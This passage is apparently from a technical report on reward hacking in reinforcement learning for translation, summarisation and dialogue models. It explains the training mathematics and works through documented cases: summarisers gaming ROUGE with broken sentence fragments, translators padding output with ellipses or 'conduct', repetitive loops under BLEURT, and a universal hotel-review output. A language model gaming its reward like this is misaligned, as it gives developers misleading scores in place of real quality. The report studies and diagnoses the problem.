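# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning for text generation: cases from translation, summarisation and dialogue

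## How text models are trained on rewards

Reward hacking in text generation occurs when a language model trained to raise a numerical score produces text that scores well but reads badly. Researchers have documented cases in machine translation, summarisation and dialogue. The score may count the words that a translation shares with a human translation, or it may come from a second neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In both cases, the score substitutes for human readers' judgement, and training can raise it without improving the text.

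Training usually has two stages. Developers first train the model to imitate human-written text. They then score the model's own outputs and adjust it so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Reward hacking arises in this second stage, which is called reinforcement learning.

### Generation and supervised training

A text model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given an input $x$ (a sentence to translate, say, or a user's question) and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, either the most probable or a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

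$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over outputs is called the policy, and by extension so is the model itself.

Maximum-likelihood training is the ordinary supervised method. It takes an output that a person wrote and adjusts the parameters to make that output more probable, by minimising the loss

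$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A word in the human-written text adds 0.69 to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model assigned it 0.01. At every position, the preceding tokens $y_{<t}$ come from the human-written text, even if the model would have written different ones.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave two reasons for going beyond this method. One is exposure bias, which arises because the model never trains on its own mistakes. When it generates text, it continues from its own tokens, so an early error gives it a context unlike any in its training data and leads to further errors. An older remedy fed the model some of its own words during training but kept the human text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues showed how this could go wrong. If the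 human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the target for the next position is "walk" again. Once the output differs from the human text, the human text no longer supplies the right next word, but the finished output can still be scored. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Wang and Sennrich suspected that exposure bias makes hallucinations more common when a translation model is given an unfamiliar kind of text.

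The other reason is that the scores people care about are not differentiable. Supervised training computes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. A score such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human one, depends on the parameters only through the words in the output. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves those words the same and occasionally replaces one, so the score stays flat and then jumps, which gives training no useful slope to follow. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the value of the score.

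### The REINFORCE gradient

Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward, that is, the score of output $y$ for input $x$. The aim is to maximise the expected reward of the policy's own outputs:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

The sum runs over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{40}$ possible sentences of ten words, so no computer can evaluate it directly. The log-derivative trick gets round this. Since $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = \nabla_\theta p_\theta / p_\theta$, one can replace $\nabla_\theta p_\theta$ by $p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$:

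$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{y} R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The last line is an average over the policy's own outputs, so even one sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. The reward enters only as a number that multiplies the gradient, so it can come from a formula, a neural network or a person. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same reward multiplies the gradient for every token. If a good translation contains one wrong word, the update reinforces the wrong word along with the rest.

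This estimator is the core of REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992 and which is the basic member of the family of policy-gradient methods. In its plain form it has an awkward property when the reward is BLEU. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, so every sample that scores anything at all receives a push upwards. The usual cure is a baseline $b$, a typical reward that the algorithm subtracts from each sample's reward:

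$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[ \left(R(x,y) - b\right) \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output, the subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

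The baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. Suppose the policy draws two translations of a sentence, which score 0.30 and 0.50, and the baseline is 0.40. The weights are then −0.10 and +0.10, so the update pushes the probability of the first translation down and that of the second up. Without the baseline, the weights would be 0.30 and 0.50, and the update would push both probabilities up, the second harder. Over very many samples the better translation would still gain on the worse one, but any single update would favour whatever the policy happened to draw. The difference can be large in practice. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a German–English model to a new domain with BLEU as the reward. The model scored 20.35 BLEU at the start, 22.62 after plain policy-gradient training,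 and 24.53 when the training used a running-average baseline instead.

The calculation doesn't use the reason a translation scored 0.50, so the update is the same even if the score came from a quirk in the scoring method.

Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that REINFORCE is close to supervised learning. At each position, the update has the same form as in maximum-likelihood training, except that it uses the model's own sampled word instead of the human's and is multiplied by the reward minus the baseline. In effect, training makes outputs that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely, so the model must already produce some passable outputs. A model with random parameters writes gibberish, practically all of which scores zero, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge from one. They therefore began with a model already trained by maximum likelihood, which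 remains the normal practice. The supervised model from which reinforcement learning begins is called the starting model. Tokens to which it gives high probability appear in more samples and receive more updates, which may increase peakiness (the concentration of probability on the few most likely next tokens).

Three methods related to REINFORCE recur in the literature. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) introduced minimum risk training to neural translation in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*. It samples a set of candidate translations for each source sentence, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and minimises the expected loss over the set. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. PPO removes the incentive to move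 a token's probability more than a set proportion, such as 20%, from its value when the policy sampled the batch. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward, which serves as the baseline, from each output's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

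These methods differ in stability and in how much computation they need, but all of them train the model to increase whatever reward the developer supplies. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) therefore argued in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* that the choice of algorithm is a separate issue from whether bad text receives high rewards.

### The KL penalty

Developers often add a term that ties the policy to the starting model. Writing $p_0$ for the starting model, the objective becomes

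$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[ R(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two distributions lie apart:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[ \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} \right]$$

In practice this often amounts to a deduction from each sample's reward. If the policy has made an output 100 times as probable as it was under the starting model, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 4.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the deduction is 0.46. There is no deduction for an output whose probability has not changed. The deduction is largest for text that the policy is now likely to produce but the starting model would hardly ever have produced. It does not depend on quality, so a real improvement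 is penalised as much as degenerate text whose probability has risen by the same factor.

The KL penalty, which is easily confused with the limit inside PPO, measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference policy. PPO restrains each round of updates relative to the policy at the start of that round, so the policy can still move far from the reference over many small rounds.

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated into 2026), most training on human preferences still uses a KL penalty, but many recipes for training models to reason on problems with checkable answers have dropped it. The protection it gives varies, and Pang and colleagues found cases where even a large penalty weight $\beta$ did not remove the bad behaviour.

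### Kinds of reward

Training raises a score called the proxy reward, which is meant to measure the text's true quality. Careful human readers are usually the best available judges of true quality. Most work on text uses one of four kinds of proxy.

Word-overlap scores compare the output with a human-written translation or summary, called the reference. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the proportions of the output's single words, word pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and marks down outputs that are too short. ROUGE-2, common in summarisation, is the proportion of the reference's word pairs that occur in the output. Both are quick to compute and easy to understand, but RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7* notes that a valid translation in different words scores poorly. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. When Ranzato and colleagues trained a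 headline-writing model on ROUGE-2, its ROUGE-2 score rose from the supervised model's 13.01 to 16.22, while its BLEU score fell from 8.16 to 5.80. This shows that a gain on one plausible measure need not carry over to another, but not that the headlines got worse, since neither score measures quality directly.

Learned metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings of text. BLEURT and COMET are the best known in translation. Learned metrics can give credit to a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference, and they can replace BLEU in the same training algorithms. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), for example, uses them in minimum risk training.

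Quality estimation scores a translation by comparing it with the source text alone. Developers can therefore use it on any sentence in the source language, including the great majority that no one has translated, but the reward then doesn't depend on a human translation.

Reward models are networks trained on human preferences between outputs. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The network learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the probability of an annotator preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Chat assistants are usually trained with reward models, since their prompts seldom have a single correct reference answer.

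### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while true quality stalls or falls. Skalse and colleagues gave a formal version in 2022, which Pang and colleagues restate. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's expected scores under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

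so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress by the first measure and is a loss by the second. This condition is easy to meet, since it requires only that such policies exist. A documented case requires more, namely that training actually carried a model from something like $\pi$ to something like $\pi'$.

Pang and colleagues prefer the term "reward gaming" because other writers also use "reward hacking" for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that produces the reward, for instance by running code that alters it. In this report, "reward hacking" excludes tampering. It covers cases such as a translation model repeating a phrase because BLEURT overrates it, where the scorer works as built but scores the wrong things highly.

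A proxy can also be inaccurate without inviting reward hacking. Suppose that the proxy equals true quality plus an error. If the error is random, with an average of zero for every output, it cancels out of the expected gradient: training becomes slower and less steady but still heads towards better text. If the error depends on the text, so that the proxy equals $Q(y) + e(y)$, the gradient acquires an extra term,

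$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[ e(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

which moves the policy towards whatever the proxy overrates. Pang and colleagues offer the example of annotators who carelessly label every long paragraph as effective negotiation. A reward model trained on their labels would give high scores to long nonsense, and a policy trained on that reward model would learn to write it. The number of errors therefore matters less than whether they share a feature that the policy can learn to produce. BLEU and neural scorers alike return the same score every time they meet the same text, so scoring it again does nothing to average their errors away.

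Overfitting is also different from reward hacking. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. In reward hacking, as Lambert explains, the model does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy no longer matches what people wanted. A rising reward on new inputs is therefore not evidence against reward hacking. Detecting it requires a second measurement that wasn't used in training, preferably one made by people reading the outputs.

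## Word-overlap scores as rewards in translation and summarisation

Researchers used BLEU and ROUGE to evaluate systems before anyone used them as rewards. IBM researchers devised BLEU in 2001 so that developers of translation systems could check each change without waiting for human judges. Papineni (2002) explained in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that once people have translated a test set, a program can score any number of systems against it in seconds. ROUGE does the same job for summaries. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the model samples, so fast automatic scores were an obvious choice of reward.

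### Scoring a sentence by hand

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) illustrates its scores with the reference "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a text shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the reference.

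| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| the gunman kill police | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 |
| the gunman police killed | 4/4 | 2/3 | 2/4 |

"Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores, although the second reverses who killed whom. "The gunman police killed" is not a complete sentence, but it scores higher than both on these two measures. Only ROUGE-L ranks the accurate sentence first, because it considers word order across the whole text. Researchers often use a version of these scores that also counts how much of the output matches the reference, so that a long output does not score higher just by containing more words.

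BLEU divides by the number of words and phrases in the output, not in the reference:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the proportion of $n$-word sequences in the output that match a reference. BP, the brevity penalty, is $e^{1-r/c}$ if the output's length $c$ is below the reference length $r$, and 1 otherwise. Without this penalty, which Papineni compared to a "cheating detector", an output of a few safe words would score very well. Another safeguard limits the credit for a repeated word to the number of times it occurs in a reference.

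Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, worked through a machine translation that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends "which will to Miami, Florida". It has 18 tokens, including punctuation. Compared with four human translations, it matches 15 of 18 single words, 10 of 17 pairs, 5 of 16 triples and 3 of 15 four-word sequences. One of the references is also 18 tokens long, so there is no brevity penalty, and the score is

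$$\left(\tfrac{15}{18} \times \tfrac{10}{17} \times \tfrac{5}{16} \times \tfrac{3}{15}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.42$$

or 42 on the 0–100 scale that most papers use. All the matching sequences lie inside eight pieces of the sentence. Anyone can shuffle those pieces without losing a match, which gives 8! = 40,320 versions that score at least as well. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm".

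Translation systems rarely produced such scrambles on their own, and the scores agreed well with human opinion on their actual output. Papineni reported a correlation of 0.99 with human judgements for Chinese–English translation and 0.98 for Arabic–English. For 100-word summaries of single articles, Lin found correlations between ROUGE-L and human ratings of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the test set and the number of references. For 100-word summaries of several articles together, the correlations were only 0.49 to 0.65. Lin's judges rated how much of the important content a summary covered, so a high correlation with their ratings is weak evidence that the summaries were pleasant, or even possible, to read.

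BLEU's agreement with human judges also depended on which systems researchers compared. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, human judges ranked one entry first and BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine-translated phrases and editing the result. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated that BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in the judges' adequacy ratings when they left the entry out, and 14% when they included it. They suggested that BLEU might be valid only for comparing systems that are similar enough. A model trained to raise BLEU may become unlike the systems on which researchers had checked the score.

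### Training on the scores

Ranzato and colleagues used BLEU and ROUGE-2 as rewards in a training method they named MIXER. It starts with the usual supervised training. REINFORCE then trains only the last two or three words of each sentence, while maximum-likelihood training continues on the words before them. The REINFORCE portion grows in steps until it covers the whole sentence. With BLEU as the reward, the BLEU score of a German–English model for TED talk subtitles rose from 17.74 to 20.73.

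Training the headline model on ROUGE-2 lowered its BLEU score, but training it on BLEU raised both scores, to 9.32 BLEU and 15.1 ROUGE-2. Training on ROUGE-2 may have failed to raise BLEU because the version of ROUGE-2 used does not penalise extra words.

Ranzato and colleagues reported these scores and a few sample outputs, but no human ratings. In one sample, the source sentence was a warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical extra measures. The MIXER headline began "greece does not take radical measures", which reuses the source's words but turns a condition into a fact. The supervised model's headline was poor too, so the sample does not show that reinforcement learning caused the error. The experiments showed that training could raise the scores, but did not test whether readers would notice any benefit.

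### Google's translation system

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) described the neural system that was to replace Google's phrase-based one, which assembled translations from stored phrases. They trained the new system by maximum likelihood until it stopped improving, then refined it with reinforcement learning. They also asked readers to judge its translations.

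BLEU is awkward as a reward for single sentences, because it can give zero to an output that matches most of the reference's words. "Police kill the gunman" scores zero against Lin's reference, "police killed the gunman", because the two share no three-word sequence. Wu and colleagues therefore used a variant, GLEU. It counts the sequences of one to four words that the output and reference share, divides that count by the total number of such sequences in each, and takes the smaller result. "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" both score 4/10, while "the gunman police killed" scores 6/10. GLEU thus avoids the problem with zeros but can still give the wrong sentence a higher score.

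They combined the expected reward with the maximum-likelihood objective. If $y^*$ is the human translation of $x$, the mixed objective for one sentence is

$$J_{\text{mixed}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right] + \alpha \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

with $\alpha$ typically 0.017. The baseline was the mean reward of 15 sampled translations.

For English–French, refinement with reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models. For English–German it made no real difference (24.67 before, 24.60 after), although the score on the development data had risen by about 0.4. Some of the French gain could also be achieved more simply, by changing how the system searched for translations. On development data, refinement added 1.7 BLEU when the system just searched for the most probable translation, but only 0.8 when the search also corrected for length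 and favoured translations that covered the whole source sentence. Wu and colleagues inferred that refinement had partly taught the model to avoid leaving things out or adding too much.

They then combined eight models into one system and gave its English–French translations of 500 sentences to raters fluent in both languages, who scored them from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Refinement had raised this system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the raters' average score went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations received 4.82.

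Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match what raters value. The second can be roughly checked against the phrase-based system, which scored 37.0 BLEU and 3.87 with the raters. The unrefined neural system scored 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 rating points higher. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU would raise the rating by about 0.14 points. But the rate comes from two very different kinds of system, and Wu and colleagues gave no margin of error for the ratings.

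This technically meets the definition of reward hacking, because the proxy rose while measured quality stalled, but it is a weak case. A difference of 0.02 points is compatible with a small real improvement or with none, and Wu and colleagues described no recognisable fault that training had made more common. The BLEU gain is also hard to interpret, since later researchers found that even a constant reward can raise BLEU. The safer reading is that BLEU was a weak proxy for quality. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data, where the new system still made about 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based one.

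### ROUGE without readability

Summarisation supplied a much clearer case. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained models to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles in a few sentences, using ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model produced one random sample $y^s$ and one output $\hat{y}$ built from the most probable word at each step. The score of $\hat{y}$ served as the baseline:

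$$L_{\text{rl}} = \left(R(\hat{y}) - R(y^s)\right) \log p_\theta(y^s \mid x)$$

Paulus and colleagues trained one model on this loss alone and another on a mixture with the maximum-likelihood loss:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{rl}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ml}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

Both models started from the same supervised model. Five crowdworkers rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written the summary was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). They did not know which model had written each summary.

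| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst ratings. Its most common fault was a string of short, broken-off sentences towards the end. Its summary of an article about the Bahrain Grand Prix, for example, started well enough but ended with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the supervised model's and 44.00 for the mixed model's. The reward did not depend on whether sentences were finished, and even the stray "And" at the end earned credit because the human-written summary contains that word.

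This is fully reward hacking, because the proxy rose while both human ratings fell, and the outputs had a specific defect that the proxy could not detect. The ratings may understate the problem, because at test time Paulus and colleagues prevented all their models from using any three-word sequence twice. ROUGE-2 caused a different problem when they tried it as the reward, with summaries almost always running to the maximum length and often stopping mid-sentence.

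The mixed model scored 1.29 points lower on ROUGE-1 than the ROUGE-only model but 2.86 points higher on readability. It also did slightly better than the supervised model in every column of the table, so a higher ROUGE score can go with better summaries. The supervised loss can matter even with a weight of only 0.0016, because the reinforcement loss is multiplied by the difference between two ROUGE scores. That difference is usually small and changes sign from sample to sample, whereas the supervised loss always pushes the model towards human-written text.

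The ratings did not cover accuracy. The mixed model's summary of the same article contains the grammatical but false claim that the driver Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". The paper's abstract gives the ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and then reports that human raters found the summaries better, but the score comes from the ROUGE-only model and the favourable ratings were for the mixed one.

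Google kept a supervised term throughout, so its refined system corresponds to the mixed model here. Google did not report what happened without that term.

### Rewards for salience and entailment

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used a mixed loss for readability in all their reinforcement learning experiments, citing Google's work and that of Paulus and colleagues. They did not retest training without the mixed loss. They aimed to fix the reward itself, since ROUGE gives every word equal weight and does not measure whether a summary is true.

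Their first new reward, ROUGESal, is a version of ROUGE-L that gives important words more weight. The weights come from a network trained on a reading-comprehension dataset to predict which words people had marked as answers to questions. Their second, Entail, uses a classifier to estimate the probability that each sentence of the output follows logically from the human-written summary, then averages these probabilities. To train on two rewards, they alternated between them from one batch of examples to the next.

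Entail gave misleadingly high scores to very short sentences, presumably because a sentence that asserts little is easily entailed. Pasunuru and Bansal therefore multiplied the score by the ratio of the output's length to the reference's. As written, that ratio has no upper limit, so a summary twice as long as the reference would have its score doubled. The correction could therefore introduce a bias towards long summaries, though they did not report that any model exploited this.

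ROUGE-1 rose from 39.41 for the supervised model to 39.99 with ordinary ROUGE-L as the reward and 40.43 with ROUGESal and Entail together. The gain was larger on a separate set of news articles not used in training, where the scores were 35.50, 35.97 and 38.95 in the same order. Another test measured how many of the words that fill the blanks in a set of comprehension questions appeared in the summaries. The share was 59.36% for the supervised model, 60.67% with ROUGE-L and 64.66% with ROUGESal. This is better evidence than a rise in the ROUGESal score would be, because the questions were not used in the reward. For entailment, the improvement over the ROUGE-trained model was small, from 28.23% to 28.98%, and was measured with the same classifier that had supplied the reward.

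Crowdworkers compared 100 summaries from the model trained on both new rewards with summaries from a supervised system that See, Liu and Manning published in 2017. For relevance, they preferred the new model's summary in 55 cases and the older system's in 34. For readability, the counts were 54 and 33. The rest were ties. Human judgement therefore agreed with the proxy, and there is no sign of reward hacking. But the raters did not see summaries from the model trained on plain ROUGE-L, so their preferences do not show how much the new rewards contributed.

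### What replaced word overlap

Researchers later looked for scores that reflect meaning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) warned that using ROUGE as the only reward could cause repetition and less fluent text. It instead used BERTScore, which compares words by a language model's numerical representations of them in context, so synonyms can earn credit. One model was trained on BERTScore alone, with no supervised term. The experiments also dropped the ban on repeated three-word sequences so that any repetition caused by training would be visible.

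In translation, learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET have since taken over much of BLEU's role as a reward, while developers of summarisers and chat assistants turned to reward models trained on human preferences. BLEU is still useful for catching faults in a system quickly, but it has become a poorer guide to quality as translations have improved, because it penalises valid rewording.

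## Translation models trained on learned quality scores

Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET looked like better rewards than BLEU because their scores agree much more closely with human ratings. Researchers who trained translation models on these metrics found the scores easy to raise, but some of the models began to produce nonsense.

### How a learned metric is trained

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, started from BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. BERT reads the reference $y^*$ and the output $y$ together and turns the pair into a list of numbers $v(y^*, y)$. A final layer converts those numbers into a predicted rating:

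$$\hat{h} = w \cdot v(y^*, y) + b$$

Training adjusts the whole network to bring its predictions close to the ratings $h_i$ that people gave to $N$ translations, by minimising the average squared error:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_i - \hat{h}_i\right)^2$$

The ratings come from WMT, an annual translation competition whose organisers collect human judgements of the entries. COMET also learns from WMT ratings but takes the source sentence as an additional input, as *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains.

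Human ratings are scarce, and Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 to train on for their test on the 2017 competition. They therefore first trained the network on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs. They made these by altering sentences from Wikipedia, replacing some words with BERT's guesses, translating sentences into another language and back, and deleting words at random. For each pair, the network learned to predict BLEU, ROUGE and several other automatic scores. On the 2017 ratings, BLEURT's correlation with human judgement averaged 0.82 over seven language pairs, compared with 0.48 for BLEU calculated sentence by sentence.

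That comparison used translations submitted by competition entrants. Sellam and colleagues warned that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart, because systems improve. Reinforcement learning can also produce outputs unlike those on which a metric was tested, as with BLEU.

### The first trial of BLEURT as a reward

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, gave two reasons to expect better results from BLEURT than from BLEU. BLEU treats all phrases that do not match the reference alike, whereas BLEURT can distinguish a near-synonym from a serious mistake. BLEURT also imitates human ratings, so it might balance accuracy, fluency and completeness roughly as people do. The researchers also wanted to know whether training would merely teach the model to fool BERT with meaningless text.

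For each source sentence, their method found ten high-probability translations and made the one with the best BLEURT score more probable relative to the one with the worst. They trained models for four language pairs, all into English, and BLEURT rose for every pair. For Japanese–English, it rose from 0.154 to 0.202, while BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75.

Crowdworkers then compared the new translations with those from the starting models, using 50 sentences for each of three language pairs. For accuracy of meaning, the new translations won 24% of the comparisons and lost 22%. For fluency, they won and lost 21% each. The largest difference was in coverage, meaning how much of the source's content the translation kept, where they won 23% and lost 17%. Shu and colleagues concluded that training had produced meaningful improvements and had not simply hacked the metric.

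The ratings show that the translations had not collapsed, but they are weak evidence of improvement because the lead in coverage is about nine comparisons out of 150. As with Google's training on BLEU, the score rose clearly, but readers could detect little difference.

### Rewarding words that experts would pass

In their first translation experiment, Pang and colleagues rewarded the policy token by token, because a single score for a whole sentence doesn't show which words were wrong. They used a dataset in which experts had marked up to five of the most serious errors in each Chinese–English translation, and trained a classifier to predict whether each token lay in an error-free stretch. In the translation "state-owned enterprises and advantageous private enterprises entered the revolutionary base area", the experts had marked "advantageous" and "revolutionary base area" as errors, so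 the classifier learned to score those words 0 and the others 1.

If $r_t$ is the classifier's score for token $t$, the reward for a translation is the sum

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

and the update weights each token by its own score plus the scores of all later tokens, minus a baseline.

The classifier had learned to score certain tokens highly almost regardless of context. Experts had accepted 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in the data, presumably because the translators and systems had mostly used them correctly. The classifier gave ellipses scores close to 1 throughout training, and the policy learned to add them. By the end, more than three quarters of the translations it sampled contained one. The total reward rose, but BLEU on the development data stayed at or below 21.0 in every run, compared with 23.1 for the starting model.

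Defining $R$ as a sum of token scores may have made this worse, because an extra token with a score near 1 adds nearly 1 to $R$. Pang and colleagues used a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, which deducts only about 0.46 for a hundredfold rise in probability, so the extra ellipsis would still increase the reward after the penalty.

When Pang and colleagues retrained the classifier and the policy, other words replaced the ellipsis. "Conduct" made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the expert data, and about 95% of its occurrences were in error-free stretches. One policy used it where it made no sense. A sentence about countries reporting evidence of Zika transmission became one in which they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". Another output ended with people who "have been able to conduct attention". In another run, the overused phrase was "in accordance with".

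A developer could ban any one of these expressions, but Pang and colleagues expected the policy to find others, perhaps less conspicuous ones. They illustrated the problem with a game of whack-a-mole in the slides for their 2023 conference talk, but did not test a ban. They also did not collect human ratings of the translations, so the evidence of lower quality consists of the BLEU scores and the examples. The examples are the stronger evidence, since BLEU also fell in Shu and colleagues' experiment without any clear loss of quality.

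### BLEURT and repetition

Pang and colleagues' second translation experiment used BLEURT itself, in a small version with about 30 million parameters. They trained a German–English model with REINFORCE and a KL penalty, and its BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5 on a 0–100 scale, a success by the usual standard.

The problem appeared in long translations. For source texts of more than 180 tokens, Pang and colleagues measured what share of the three-token sequences in each translation were repeats. The share was 12% for the human translations. The policy's translations became steadily more repetitive as BLEURT rose. One sample, with a share of 39.7%, begins as a list of fictional orphans and foster children and ends by repeating "and then, you know".

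BLEURT's scores did not discourage this because its training data contained almost no examples from which the network could learn that loops are bad. Of the 247,157 rated translations, only 58 had a repetition share above 40%, and only 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens. Systems good enough to enter WMT rarely got stuck in loops. The artificial data for the original BLEURT did not fill this gap, because none of the three ways of altering sentences deliberately repeated phrases. According to *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), the developers of a later version added pairs of unrelated sentences to improve its scores for very bad translations, but a looping translation of the right sentence is a different kind of fault.

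Pang and colleagues checked BLEURT's scores for samples from the first 45,000 training steps. Among translations of long texts, those with more than 40% repetition averaged 42.7, and those with less than 20% averaged 42.3. The two groups therefore earned nearly the same reward in training, although a reader would see a great difference between them.

Equal scores explain why training did not remove repetition, but not why repetition increased. The 0.4-point advantage is small, and the two groups may have contained translations of different texts. The starting model may be part of the reason. Pang and colleagues note that models trained by maximum likelihood often give repetitive text a high probability. If the starting model did so, a KL penalty would deduct little for repetition. In their experiment, repetition remained a problem even with a large penalty weight.

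The rise in the average score also hid the fault, because texts of this length are rare. A developer who checked only the BLEURT score or read only short samples would have seen nothing wrong.

### Universal translations

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan and colleagues reported a failure that affects the whole translation, whereas repetition in long texts affects only part of the output. They took translation models already trained by maximum likelihood and trained them further on one metric at a time, using minimum risk training with 12 candidate translations per sentence. They did this for English paired with German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions.

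After training on BLEURT, the English–German model stopped translating. It tended to produce a clumsy, repetitive German review of a well-situated hotel with obliging staff, whatever the source sentence was. The review included the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful". The two most common versions appeared 689 and 386 times in the translations of a 3,003-sentence test set, together making up 36% of the output.

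The review is what Yan and colleagues call a universal translation: a text that scores highly against any reference, related or not. On a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, BLEURT gave it these scores:

| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| "a" | 0.897 |
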